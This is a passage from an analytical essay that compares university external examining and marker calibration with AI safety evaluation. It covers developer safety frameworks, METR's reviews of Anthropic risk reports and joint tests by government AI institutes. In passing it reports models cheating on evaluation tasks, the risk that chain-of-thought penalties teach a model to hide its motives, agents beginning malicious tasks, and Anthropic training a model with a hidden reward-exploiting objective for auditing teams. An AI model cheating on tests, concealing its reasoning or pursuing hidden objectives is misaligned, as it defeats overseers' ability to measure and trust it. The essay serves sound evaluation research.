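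Her case is persuasive on usefulness but thinner on comparability. Much of her argument on comparability concerns reputation, and she concedes that examiners can interpret and apply standards inconsistently. The review she proposes would also begin with process, by checking whether universities follow the twelve principles. A university could follow them all while its 2:1s remained easier to get than its neighbour's. In a comment on her article, Chris Rust criticised it for leaving out the need for each subject community to calibrate its standards.

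No decision on the future of external examining in England appears to have been made by early December 2026. QAA held an online discussion, *Forum for Thought* (2025), in November 2025, partly to gather ideas that might influence the government. The following June, Smith's letter to the sector, *Higher education student outcomes and quality* (2026), set out the government's plans. They included tying fee increases to quality ratings, limiting recruitment at weaker providers and legislating to restrict the growth of some courses with poor earnings, but did not include external examining. Schools Week reported that Lucy Powell has since become education secretary, so a different secretary of state will be responsible for the white paper's promise.

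The regulator has partly shifted its attention to another threat to standards. According to EconoTimes' *England Regulator Urges Universities to Make AI-Era Grades Reliable* (November 2026), the Office for Students has told universities that their assessments must reliably measure what students know and can do, and that universities that fall short could face sanctions. It is concerned that generative AI can produce high-scoring work that reveals little about the student's own skills. If so, two universities could agree on the mark an essay deserves even when that mark doesn't reflect the student's ability.

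External examining has firmer official backing in Scotland, but a different kind of problem has arisen there. After QAA found systemic risks to quality and standards at the University of Glasgow, the Scottish Funding Council commissioned QAA to review assessment and its related policies and procedures nationally. The review starts from process standards, but the council ordered it because poor procedures might harm academic standards.

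Some universities have changed the role without waiting for a government decision. Under the University of Staffordshire's *External examining policy for taught provision*, which applies from 2026–27, "External Quality Advisors" provide academic assurance in each subject and comments aimed at improving courses. Staffordshire keeps the title of external examiner for certain apprenticeships. QAA also lists changes at Queen's University Belfast, which now takes a risk-based approach to external examining, and at Kingston, where externals attend only a sample of the boards that decide students' progress and awards. These changes may well put examiners' time to better use, but none of them by itself shows examiners more of how other universities mark.

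### Safety frameworks as standards that developers set for themselves

An AI auditor faces the same two questions. A developer's published safety framework sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. An auditor can check whether the developer kept to those rules. This check is useful because a company that ignores its own framework is more dangerous than a reader of that framework would expect. But it answers only the question of whether the developer followed its own rules. METR checked Anthropic's account of its July models against the company's own threshold. Even if METR had agreed with the whole account, the review would not have shown that those models were as safe as OpenAI's.

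For one thing, developers draw their lines in different places. Three companies published thresholds for help with biological weapons in 2025, in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April), version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (May) and version 3 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September). Developers revise these documents, so later editions may word the lines differently. In paraphrase, the 2025 thresholds were:

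| Developer and threshold | Whom the model helps | What the help leads to |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" capability | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Creating a known biological or chemical threat |
| Anthropic, "CBRN-3" | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Creating or obtaining a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and deploying it |
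| Google DeepMind, "CBRN uplift 1" | Actors with low to medium resources | Additional expected harm on a severe scale, in the company's reference scenarios |

The three descriptions sound alike, as the marking criteria did at Universities A and B, but they could give different results for the same model. Suppose a model can coach a science graduate through growing a known pathogen but gives no useful help with releasing it. OpenAI's threshold concerns creating the threat, so the model would probably cross it. Anthropic's wording also mentions deployment, so a company using that wording could reasonably conclude that the model falls short. Under Google DeepMind's, the answer depends on how much additional harm the company expects in scenarios it chose itself. Three auditors could each report full compliance, even though one company had added strong safeguards and another had not.

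Even identical wording would leave room for disagreement. OpenAI measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021. A developer that used a later baseline, when better tools were available, would find that the same model added less. Someone also has to decide how much help is "meaningful" or "significant", much as the historians had to decide what counted as relevant evidence.

Developers may behave more alike than their frameworks suggest. In 2025 Anthropic applied stricter biological safeguards to Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI did the same for ChatGPT agent, both as a precaution and without having established that the model had reached the threshold that would require them. That is reassuring about those two releases, but the outcome depended on how cautious each company chose to be, which an outsider can't tell from either framework.

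The other senses of comparability also have AI counterparts. OpenAI uses the label "High" for both cyber and biological capabilities, but the two may not be equally dangerous, just as a first in history may not be as hard to earn as a first in physics. And if a developer rewrites its framework, "below the threshold" may mean something different this year than it did last year.

UK examiners can at least appeal to something outside the department, because no single university wrote the national descriptions of an honours degree, however vague they may be. The main AI rules provide no equivalent. Under California's SB 53, a large developer must follow the framework it publishes, but it defines its own thresholds for catastrophic risk. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice must document more, but they still set their own criteria for acceptable risk and have to justify them. An auditor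 working under either text can hold a developer to its own commitments. To find out whether two developers are equally safe, someone would have to put both companies' models through the same tests, with the same baseline and similar effort at elicitation, and judge the results against a threshold that neither company set.

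## Whether expert examiners agree

A verdict on two models or two history essays means little unless different experts would reach it, even when the tests and threshold are the same. A department normally gets one examiner's view of its marking. If an equally qualified examiner would have taken a different view, the report depends on whom the university appointed as well as on the students' work.

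### Twenty-four examiners, twenty pieces of work

The study of examiners' roles that QAA and the Higher Education Academy commissioned also tested directly whether examiners agree. Bloxham, Hudson and colleagues recruited 24 examiners from 20 UK universities, six each in chemistry, history, psychology and nursing (*External peer review of assessment*, 2015). A week before an interview, each examiner received five pieces of student work in their own subject, to read as though marking them. The original markers had placed all five on the borderline between a 2:1 and a 2:2. Everyone except the chemists also received the marking criteria. The researchers withheld the marks, the university and year of study, and the weight of the module.

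Much of what examiners know about standards is hard for them to put into words, so the researchers didn't simply ask what makes a good essay. They used a repertory grid, a technique that grew out of the psychologist George Kelly's work on how people make sense of experience. It worked as follows:

1. The researcher chose three of the five pieces and asked how two of them were alike and different from the third.
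2. The examiner described the quality that the pair shared and the contrasting quality of the odd one out. One examiner, for instance, said that two assignments had a good academic style while the third used colloquial language. Each pair of opposites is a "construct", in effect one of the examiner's personal marking criteria.
3. They repeated this with other trios until they had used all ten possible combinations or run out of time.
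4. The examiner scored all five pieces on each construct, from 1 (like the pair) to 5 (like the odd one out).
5. The examiner gave each piece an overall grade and ranked the constructs by importance.

The paper prints one completed grid, evidently a historian's. Four of its seven constructs are below, slightly reworded. A score of 1 isn't always good, because the pair sometimes shared a weakness.

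| Quality at 1 | A | B | C | D | E | Quality at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent argument | 1 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 | Adequate argument |
| Answers the question critically | 1 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 1 | Sometimes loses the question |
| Hardly engages with other historians' debates | 3 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 5 | Engages well with them |
| Logical structure throughout | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | Loose structure |
| **Overall grade** | First | First | Low 2:1 | 59/60 | First | |

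This examiner gave firsts, which normally start at 70, to three pieces that the original markers had put at around 60. One was Essay E, even though it had the loosest structure of the five. The examiner ranked structure only fifth in importance.

The six examiners in each subject seldom agreed on how the five pieces compared. All six gave the same rank to only one of the 20 pieces, which each judged best or joint best. Each of the other 19 (the paper's "23" is an error) received at least three different ranks. Nine of the 20 were ranked best or joint best by one examiner and worst or joint worst by another. Grades for a single piece typically spanned two to three bands. If a band here means a degree class, one examiner could give a 2:2 to a piece that another gave a first.

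Examiners disagreed partly because they were looking for different things. They produced 37 constructs, few of which were common to everyone in a subject. But they also disagreed when they were looking for the same thing. At least four examiners in a subject shared each of 17 constructs, and they scored five pieces of work on each, giving 85 sets of scores to compare. In only nine sets were all the scores within about two points of each other. In 42, the scores ranged from 1 to 5, meaning one examiner saw a quality in the work where another saw its opposite.

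Some of these differences were hard to see because examiners used the same words to mean different things. Two examiners in the same subject both valued academic style, but one contrasted it with weak evaluation and the other with casual, unscientific language. They might well disagree about an essay with sharp analysis and chatty prose, while each believed they were applying the same criterion. Examiners also disagreed about how much a shared criterion mattered. Among the historians who used academic style as a criterion, its rank in importance varied from first to tenth.

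### How much the experiment can prove

Bloxham and Price (2014), in *External examiners' understanding and use of academic standards*, warned against drawing wider conclusions about consistency within a discipline, because so few examiners took part and they had so little context. The researchers were less cautious in their 2015 paper, which concludes that external review without calibration can't assure comparable standards. That may be right, but this experiment isn't enough to establish it.

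This result is hard to interpret, mainly because all five pieces in a subject started with nearly the same mark. If six examiners ranked five pieces at random, without ties, the chance that at least one would rank a given piece best and another would rank it worst is 1 − 2(4/5)⁶ + (3/5)⁶, or 52%. That would happen to about ten pieces out of 20, and the experiment found nine. We would see rankings this close to random if the examiners shared no standard, but also if they shared one and the pieces were about equally good by it. The one piece that all six put first suggests they could recognise a clear difference when there was one.

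The spread of grades is harder to explain away, since examiners with a common standard should have put all five pieces near 60. But the task encouraged them to spread their grades. They had just spent much of an hour describing how the pieces differed, and the researchers concede that some may have assumed the work came from a range of grade bands. The researchers didn't treat the grading as exacting and relied mainly on the rankings. Missing context also mattered, because in real examining the examiners would have known the module and level and seen other work from the students' year group. *Conceptual acrobatics* (Hudson, Bloxham and colleagues, 2017) reports that some of the 24 asked for contextual information before they would give a mark at all.

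SEDA's *Most assessment involves unreliable professional judgement* (2024), an essay from an association for university teaching, offers some further support. It gives a second-hand account of marking studies that a president of the British Psychological Society ran in his own degree programme. Adding second markers made the marking less consistent, and adding external markers made it much less consistent, because they brought new standards.

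Experienced examiners who don't see the original mark can't be relied on to reproduce each other's finer judgements. The experiment included no clear firsts or clear fails, so how often examiners would disagree about those remains open.

### Why examiners confirm the marks they see

Although examiners differ this much, they rarely challenge marks. Bloxham and colleagues call the rate of agreement with marks extremely high, citing a scheme in which Australia's Group of Eight research universities reviewed each other's grading. The University of Adelaide's *Group of Eight Quality Verification System* reports, for example, that in one round reviewers agreed with the grades in geology and one English course, and had some differences over those in a second English course and a politics course.

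Bloxham and colleagues think a key reason is that the mark is already on the script. An examiner who sees a 64 asks whether 64 looks right, and their own judgement shifts towards that number. Psychologists call this anchoring. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, with 1,968 participants, found smaller effects in people who felt they knew more about the subject, so examiners may be somewhat less susceptible.

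Expertise doesn't seem to fully protect examiners from being influenced by a mark they can see. *Are Moderators Moderate?* (Garry, McCool and O'Neill, 2005) tested this on politics exams and found that moderators' grades differed less from the first marker's than two independent markers' grades differed from each other. *Research into alternative marking review processes for exams* (2015), by Ofqual, England's regulator of school exams, describes a similar comparison by Murphy in 1979. Senior examiners re-marked 100 scripts with the original marks and comments visible and 100 without them. Their marks differed from the originals by an average of 2.74 on the first set and 5.51 on the second.

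Examiners clearly agree more closely when they can see the marks already given, but some of the agreement in real examining arises simply because examiners are doing what the university asks. In Durham University's *Moderation Examples*, a moderator called Anne would have given several essays different marks from Bob's. She recognises that his marks are fully justifiable, so she leaves them unchanged, which is the right response under Durham's rules. An external examiner who thinks like Anne will confirm nearly every mark, even if seeing it did not affect their own opinion.

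Seeing the first mark can sometimes help a reviewer mark more accurately. Ofqual had 32 examiners try four ways of reviewing marks on three school exam papers, and estimated each script's "true score" by averaging several blind marks. The most accurate method, in which two blind markers discussed their differences, put 86% of scripts within two marks of the true score, compared with 74% for the original marks. An ordinary review with the marks visible came second, ahead of a single blind re-mark, even though basing the true score on blind marks should if anything have favoured blind marking. The first mark contains information that can help a reviewer avoid some new errors. School exams have tighter mark schemes than university essays, so the ranking of methods might be different for degrees. In either setting, though, a reviewer who relies on the first mark isn't giving a fully separate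 opinion, so their agreement is weaker evidence that the mark is right.

A better experiment could separate anchoring from Anne's kind of restraint. Researchers would give examiners the usual context and a mixture of clear and borderline work. For each script, they would randomly assign examiners to see the original mark, a mark eight points higher or lower, or no mark. Each examiner would give their own mark and, if shown one, say whether it was justifiable. Anchored examiners would shift their own marks towards the mark they saw, while examiners who were only showing restraint would approve that mark without changing their own. Researchers could also use the altered marks to learn how large an error has to be before an examiner objects, which is probably what a university most needs to know.

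### Agreement beyond chance

Two examiners can also agree often because nearly all the work falls into one category. Suppose they separately check 100 marks and call each one sound or unsound. The table gives invented results for two departments, one where both examiners find most marks sound and one where they find about half sound.

| | Mostly sound | Evenly split |
|---|---|---|
| Both say sound | 91 | 46 |
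| Only the first examiner says sound | 4 | 4 |
| Only the second examiner says sound | 4 | 4 |
| Both say unsound | 1 | 46 |
| Raw agreement | 92% | 92% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 90.5% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.16 | 0.84 |

Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the examiners agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each gave verdicts at random, at their own overall rate of "sound" verdicts. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. In the first department each examiner says "sound" 95% of the time, so pₑ = 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905, and kappa is 0.015 / 0.095, or 0.16. Both departments could report 92% agreement, but in the first the examiners doubted nine marks between them, and both doubted only one of them.

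Kappa tends to be low when one verdict is rare, even if the examiners are competent. It also can't detect anchoring, since an examiner who copied every one of a colleague's verdicts would produce a kappa of 1. A high confirmation rate is therefore good evidence of a shared standard only if it exceeds the rate expected by chance and the examiners reached their verdicts separately.

### How far AI evaluators differ

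Nobody appears to have published an AI version of the 2015 experiment, which would have several evaluators test the same model separately and then compare results. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 consists mostly of one evaluator's stated uncertainty and of disputes between evaluators and developers.

Some differences between evaluators would be just measurement error. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long humans take to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. According to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, METR estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. If one evaluator reported 10 hours and another reported 50, both would be within that interval.

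Experts disagree about elicitation. Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4 often made clear errors on tasks needing more than tens of minutes of independent work. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR thought the model might reliably do hour-long software tasks with a much more expensive set-up, such as one that makes 1,000 attempts and picks the most common answer. METR accepted that this would be impractical and wasn't strong evidence of danger. Anthropic and METR disagreed partly about what counts as an ability, as the examiners did about academic style.

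Anthropic and METR later disagreed about how well Claude Opus 4.6 could complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. Anthropic regarded its result as roughly the most the model could do. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR expected extra training to produce higher scores. Anthropic then told METR privately that its own experiments had methodological problems and that the model probably performed worse than reported. The published score may therefore have been too high for the model as tested, yet still too low for what the model could do with extra training.

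Scoring can differ even within one organisation. METR counted five runs in which Opus 4.5 cheated on its time-horizon tasks and 19 for Opus 4.6, but it didn't present the comparison as rigorous because it had used different infrastructure and different ways of detecting cheating for the two models. Independent testers of Claude Fable 5 had a similar problem deciding how to score refusals.

The clearest case of experts disagreeing is a survey of 16 Anthropic staff, which the company mainly relied on when it judged that Opus 4.6 couldn't replace an entry-level researcher. In the final count, none of the 16 thought the model could do so within three months, even with better tools. At first, three had said this was likely and two that it was already possible, but all five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. They may have misunderstood the question, but METR thought that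 being singled out might have put pressure on them. A reader who saw only the final count wouldn't know that nearly a third of the experts had initially disagreed.

### Reviewing a conclusion that is already written

When METR reviews one of Anthropic's risk reports, it sees the company's conclusion and the whole argument for it. METR has published at least four such reviews since October 2025. Two were about sabotage, in which a model's own actions contribute to a later catastrophe, and two were about the automation of research. Each time, METR agreed that the risk was low.

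That record can't show whether METR would recognise a high-risk model. Both parties said "low" every time, so agreement by chance is 100% and kappa is undefined (zero divided by zero). The risk may have been low in every case. Selection is also possible, because Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the March 2026 review. But METR was free to say it was carrying out the review, so people would probably have noticed if it had never appeared.

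The details of the reviews are more informative than their headline conclusions. For the 2025 review, METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that training had not penalised the model for what it wrote in its chain of thought. A model penalised in this way might learn to hide bad motives instead of losing them. Anthropic first answered that any such penalty was negligible. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found that the penalty might not have been negligible, and revised its report. Blind testing of the finished model would have been unlikely to uncover this, because METR had to know about the assumption before it could question it.

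METR's review of May 2026 examined Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research. METR (2026) found the evidence inadequate because Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one and had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal before automating it fully. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone, but agreed with it because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. METR thus separated the two questions that Anne faced, whether she would have reached the same answer and whether Bob's answer was justified.

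METR's confidence in the March review also rested partly on Opus 4.6 having been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That is reasonable evidence about the model, but no one has such evidence when deciding whether to release a model.

Objections tend to disappear during a review. An earlier draft of the 2025 review listed 17 minor and six significant issues, and the published version listed nine minor and three significant ones. After Anthropic revised its 2026 sabotage report, METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones. Anthropic may have fixed the problems, or it may have persuaded its reviewers to drop their objections, much as METR suspected it had persuaded its own staff. METR published both versions of the 2026 review, so readers can see which objections it dropped. But METR withdrew or softened some because of information it received privately, and readers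 can't judge whether that information justified the changes.

A reviewer also depends on the facts the company supplies and on the scope of the document. In 2025, METR couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power had gone into its models, and it managed to interview only one employee to check the company's answers. The May 2026 review covered a single section of the risk report. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company disclosed in August that the filters had been off for these chats for eleven months. The review didn't cover this lapse because biological risk was outside that section, so a reader who took the review as a verdict on the whole report would have been misled. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) also points out that neither the report nor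 the review applied to the more capable Claude Mythos Preview.

An evaluator that builds its own case from the evidence is closer to a blind marker. METR did this in early 2026, when it assessed the risk from AI agents inside four companies. MCNAIR, which reviewed Anthropic's finding on chemical and biological risk from Claude Mythos 5.1, has called for independent assessments in that field too. An evaluator could test how much seeing a developer's conclusion matters by giving one team the developer's evidence alone and another team the same evidence with the conclusion attached. If the second team's estimates were consistently closer to the developer's, some of the agreement in earlier reviews probably came from anchoring.

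## Calibration exercises

Examiners who disagree about the same piece of work can practise on shared samples until their judgements move closer. Universities in Britain and Australia have tried this with students' work, and the government institutes that test AI have published three similar joint exercises.

### Why written criteria need examples

According to the Australian researcher Royce Sadler, calibration exercises should produce academics who grade work as similarly calibrated colleagues would, "but without constant engagement in moderation". Advance HE, the successor to the Higher Education Academy, adopted his definition of a calibrated academic in its December 2018 report, *Calibration Standards*. Calibration should enable a marker to grade future essays as colleagues elsewhere would without consulting them, whereas moderation settles the mark for one essay.

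Better wording of the criteria can't achieve this on its own. The history departments at Universities A and B both asked for "relevant evidence" but disagreed about what counts as relevant. If a committee added that a 2:1 requires appropriate use of primary sources, markers would disagree about what counts as appropriate. An actual essay that historians have agreed is a low 2:1 is a firmer standard, because a marker can judge whether a new essay is better or worse. The marker also needs to know why the example is a low 2:1, since otherwise they can't tell whether it got that grade because of its sources or in spite of them. Advance HE therefore recommends pairing each example with a description of what justified the grade.

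British academics once learned a common standard informally, through contact between departments. By the 1990s the system had grown too large for that, and its quality bodies turned to written standards, but no formal arrangement replaced the contact.

### Social moderation, step by step

The usual method of calibration is social moderation, in which assessors mark the same samples separately, compare the results and discuss them. A typical exercise runs as follows:

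1. An organiser chooses a few pieces of work and removes the names, marks and comments.
2. Each marker grades every piece alone and writes down the reasons.
3. The organiser shows everyone the full set of marks and reasons, without saying whose they are.
4. Markers discuss the differences in small groups and then all together, until they agree on a standard for each piece.
5. Everyone marks alone again, preferably on new work.

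Having markers grade separately prevents them from anchoring on each other's marks, and anonymity makes it easier for a junior lecturer to disagree with a professor. Grading new work in the last step matters because markers who grade the same essay twice may just remember what the group decided.

Suppose six historians try this exercise on the essay from University A, which relies on lecture notes and a textbook. These marks are invented.

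| Marker | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 61 |
| 2 | 54 | 62 |
| 3 | 56 | 63 |
| 4 | 58 | 63 |
| 5 | 64 | 64 |
| 6 | 66 | 65 |
| **Average** | **58** | **63** |
| **Standard deviation** | **5.5** | **1.3** |

The exercise looks like a success. The spread of the marks, measured by their standard deviation, has fallen by about three quarters. Four of the six markers began with a 2:2, and now all six give a 2:1.

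But suppose that several hundred historians, marking separately, would have given the essay an average of 57. If we treat that as the discipline's standard, we can work out how far the six markers are from it:

average squared error = (group's average − discipline's mark)² + variance

The average squared error is the square of the average error plus the variance, which is the standard deviation squared. It was 1² + 30.7, or 31.7, before the discussion and 6² + 1.7, or 37.7, afterwards. The markers agreed much more closely after the discussion but were, on the whole, slightly further from the standard. Perhaps the two most generous markers argued best, or one of them was the senior person in the room, since anonymity no longer protects people from that kind of influence once they start talking.

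Sadler's definition doesn't exclude this outcome, since it compares calibrated markers only with each other. In a real exercise, nobody knows the figure of 57. An organiser could get some idea of the problem by running two groups separately, then giving both the same new essays to mark. If one group settled around 63 and the other around 56, each would have reached a consensus without finding the discipline's standard.

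### The Degree Standards Project

The main British attempt at calibration was part of Advance HE's Degree Standards Project. Advance HE's *Calibration of standards in Geography* describes a workshop in May 2017, which the project ran with the Royal Geographical Society for eight external examiners. Beforehand, the examiners read five research proposals for final-year dissertations. They graded each one on their own university's scale and rated it against the national benchmark for geography. The case study prints the ratings of six markers, which come to these totals:

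| Rating | Proposal 1 | Proposal 2 | Proposal 3 | Proposal 4 | Proposal 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Typical | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Threshold | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Below threshold | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

One examiner thought the fourth proposal fell below the minimum for a degree, and two thought it excellent. The fifth was the only proposal on which more than half the examiners agreed.

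These ratings help with a problem in the 2015 marking experiment, where all the scripts were borderline and so may have been about equally good. A row of grades from 38 to 90 appears under the geographers' ratings, though the case study doesn't explain it. If those grades are roughly right, the proposals differed widely in quality, but the examiners still couldn't agree on their order. Some of the disagreement probably came from the benchmark's scale, which participants found hard to apply because its four levels don't correspond to degree classes.

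The workshop participants then discussed the proposals to reach a consensus. They said they found this valuable, but the case study includes no second set of ratings, so it can't show whether they would have agreed more closely on the next proposal.

The project used three designs. In the first, which came from Australia, examiners marked samples separately, saw the anonymous results and agreed on the standard of each piece, much as the geographers did. In the second, they debated sample work in order to write shared criteria, such as those for the boundary between a 2:2 and a 2:1. Musicians had to weigh technical against expressive performance, and chemists had to weigh the ability to communicate findings against understanding of the science. In the third, three or four academics reviewed work from another university without knowing which university it was or what grade the work had received.

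Besides geography, the project covered music, law, chemistry and veterinary education. Advance HE reports that markers differed in every exercise, by enough that it worries about the popular press getting hold of the figures. In general, the differences didn't seem to depend on which group of universities a marker came from. This is mildly reassuring, given the concern in the 2015 review that different kinds of university had drifted apart. But if the variation is mostly between individuals, a university can't solve the problem by appointing examiners from a different kind of institution.

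The project's general professional development course for external examiners has trained over 4,000 staff. It mainly prepares people for the role, though some sessions included a calibration activity. The project's calibration strand worked with small groups in five subjects. The 4,000 figure therefore doesn't measure how many examiners have compared their marking with that of colleagues in their own discipline.

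Advance HE acknowledged that in 2018 it was too early to say whether the exercises had improved consistency beyond the participants, or for how long, and that finding out would take a well-funded study over several years. It had also found calibration "enormously difficult" to sustain in each subject, because nothing required examiners or universities to take part. Successful exercises had depended on one committed and influential person. Three advocates of calibration wrote the report and wanted the work to continue, so these admissions are more persuasive than the enthusiasm around them.

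### The Australian accounting trials

The best evidence that calibration changes how people mark comes from Australian accounting departments. *Achievement Matters* (Hancock, Freeman and colleagues, 2015) reports on eight workshops held between 2011 and 2014. The project started with 21 academics from ten universities and grew to 35 academics from 17 institutions, including a vocational college and a private provider. Practising accountants and staff from the professional bodies also took part.

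Accounting had an advantage over most British subjects because it already had five agreed national learning standards, covering areas such as knowledge, judgement and communication. The organisers planned to calibrate two of them at the first workshop, but participants read the standards so differently that the organisers decided to concentrate on written communication, which took three workshops. Splitting it into parts such as grammar and logical flow helped. The group agreed much faster on accounting knowledge at the fourth workshop, probably because accountants are more used to judging accounting than prose.

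The academics also found that many assignments couldn't show whether a student had met the standard. A group report, for example, doesn't show whether each member can write. They concluded that reviewers should check the assignment first and judge the students' answers only if the assignment passes.

In one study within the project, participants marked the same students' work before and after a workshop, and the standard deviation of their marks fell by half. A control group that didn't attend showed no significant change. O'Connell, De Lange and colleagues (2016), in *Does calibration reduce variability in the assessment of accounting learning outcomes?*, tested marking of two of the standards, application skills and judgement. They found that the workshops made marks less variable and graders more confident.

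Halving the spread is a large effect, and the control group makes it unlikely that practice alone explains it. But the project's own seven-person team wrote the 2016 paper. The before-and-after comparison also used the same pieces of work, so memory may explain part of the improvement if the workshop discussed them. Greater confidence is welcome but proves little, because the six historians who settled on 63 would have felt more confident too. Some disagreement also remained. Hancock and colleagues found that it mattered most for borderline work, and they ended up using only two verdicts, that work met the standard or that it did not.

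The effect also seems to fade. In October 2012, reviewers assessed real students' work in their own departments some weeks after a workshop. The team became concerned that the reviewers' standards were slipping, and later produced a paper with evidence that they had. From July 2013 the project held its reviews the day after the workshop. This solved the problem there but would be hard to copy in external examining. A British examiner reads most scripts at the end of each academic year, so the effect of a single session at appointment would probably wear off before the first exam board.

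### Blind review between universities

Besides training reviewers through calibration, the accounting project checked institutions' own marks in "live reviews", which never changed a student's mark. Each institution submitted an assignment and five randomly chosen student answers, with names, marks and comments removed. Two calibrated reviewers from other institutions and one from the home institution judged them separately. If the two external reviewers disagreed, a third could decide.

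In the Group of Eight's scheme, by contrast, a single outside reviewer checks the marks already given to 5% of final-year students in a discipline. Because the reviewer can see those marks, anchoring or reluctance to challenge them may explain some of the scheme's high agreement rates, which makes those rates weaker evidence than agreement from blind reviewers.

When a single blind reviewer disagrees, however, the university can't tell whose marking is at fault. Using several reviewers helps because their individual errors partly cancel out. If one reviewer's marks have a standard deviation of 6, the average of *n* independent reviewers has a standard deviation of 6/√*n*, which is 3 for four reviewers. Calibration that halved the spread would achieve the same with one reviewer. But the two methods leave different errors. Averaging can't remove a bias that all four reviewers share, and reviewers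 who have just spent a day agreeing on standards are more likely to share one.

Advance HE thought that blind review by several academics gave departments much more powerful feedback than an external examiner's report. But these reviews took an enormous amount of preparation and worked well only when the reviewers knew the topic reasonably well.

### Joint tests by AI institutes

The nearest AI equivalent to these exercises is the work of an international network of government institutes, founded in November 2024. For its pilot that autumn, the US, UK and Singapore institutes tested the same openly available model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) published scores from two of the tests side by side:

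| Institute | School maths problems (% correct) | Reading comprehension (F1 score, out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2 (89.9 before correction) | 77.5 |
| UK | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| US | 96.4 | 82.7 |

On the maths problems, the institutes' first results differed by more than five percentage points. The institutes shared their code and the model's answers, and traced the gap to how each program picked the final answer out of the model's text and how much text the model could produce before being cut off. Once they had fixed these two technical details, Singapore's score rose to almost the same level as the American one, without anyone having to change their standards for good mathematics.

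The reading test revealed a different kind of disagreement. The American team told the model to reason step by step and spent extra time refining its instructions, while the other two teams gave basic instructions. None of the three had made a mistake, but the American score is a better measure of what the model can do with help, and the other two are better measures of what it does without much. A discussion can make this difference explicit, but the institutes would still have to decide which one they wanted to measure.

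Essay markers cannot separate errors from differences in judgement so cleanly. Two historians who gave the same essay 55 and 64 can explain their marks, but neither can give the other a log of every step to rerun.

The second exercise, in 2025, tested whether models' safeguards work in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how Singapore ran two models on prompts about crime, privacy and other risks. Human annotators from the institutes judged whether the answers were acceptable, and sometimes changed their verdicts when they saw the same prompt again. The institutes also added a "not applicable" category for answers that fitted neither verdict.

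In the third exercise, in July 2025, the institutes moved on to AI agents, which carry out tasks using software tools. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that annotators who read the same record of an agent's actions could disagree about whether it had done harm. For example, they disagreed about whether an agent may send a patient's personal data to a doctor without anonymising it. Some annotators insisted on a pass or fail for unclear cases, while others preferred "not applicable".

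Two other AI models judged the same records, and their verdicts differed from the human ones in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the judge and the language. The AI judges were usually more lenient. For instance, when an agent began a malicious task and then paused to ask a question, the humans failed it for having started, but some AI judges passed it because it hadn't finished. Someone has to decide what "refusing" means and supply examples, because more computing power wouldn't settle that disagreement.

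After feedback from the previous round, Singapore kept the AI judges' verdicts off the main annotation sheet to avoid influencing the human annotators. The verdicts were still available for reference, so the annotation was only partly blind.

The UK, EU and Australian institutes also varied the settings of two agents on cybersecurity tasks. Most changes, including those to the agents' instructions, made little difference, although instructions had seemed to matter a good deal in the 2024 reading test. More randomness in the agents' choices reduced the success rate of one model but not the other. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a setting with little effect in one test will have little effect in another. On one set of 79 tasks, each model had mixed results on about half the tasks, solving them on some of its ten attempts and failing on others, so an evaluator who ran each task only once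 could get a different result by repeating the test with the same settings.

These exercises did more to improve methods than to measure agreement. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) examined all three in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* and found that the lead institutes ran the models, while others often contributed translations, annotations or new tasks. Kenya's institute designed tasks on fraud and phishing, but there is no record of it running a model. Singapore produced most of the answers in the two language exercises, and each institute mainly judged its own languages, so we can't tell how far the institutes would have differed if each had tested the models from scratch. The 2024 pilot comes closer to such a test, but it compared benchmark scores, and the institutes did not each reach a verdict on risk.

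The network has since dropped "safety" from its name and written guidance for outside evaluators. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance was ready for the network's meeting in Seoul in July 2026. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that evaluators always use the same scoring criteria and graders when comparing models. The prompts may differ if the aim is to find the most each model can do. Evaluators should also check automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. But the guidance doesn't cover tests of safeguards or how to interpret results, and mostly leaves agents to other documents, though expert judgement matters most in these areas.

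### Tests with a known answer

AI evaluators can build a test case whose answer is known, which essay markers can't do. In an experiment published in March 2025, Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective. The objective was to get high scores from the programs that rated its answers during training, even where this made the answers worse for users. The model had learned, for example, that these programs supposedly gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate, so it added chocolate where it didn't belong. Anthropic then asked four teams who didn't know the objective to investigate the model.

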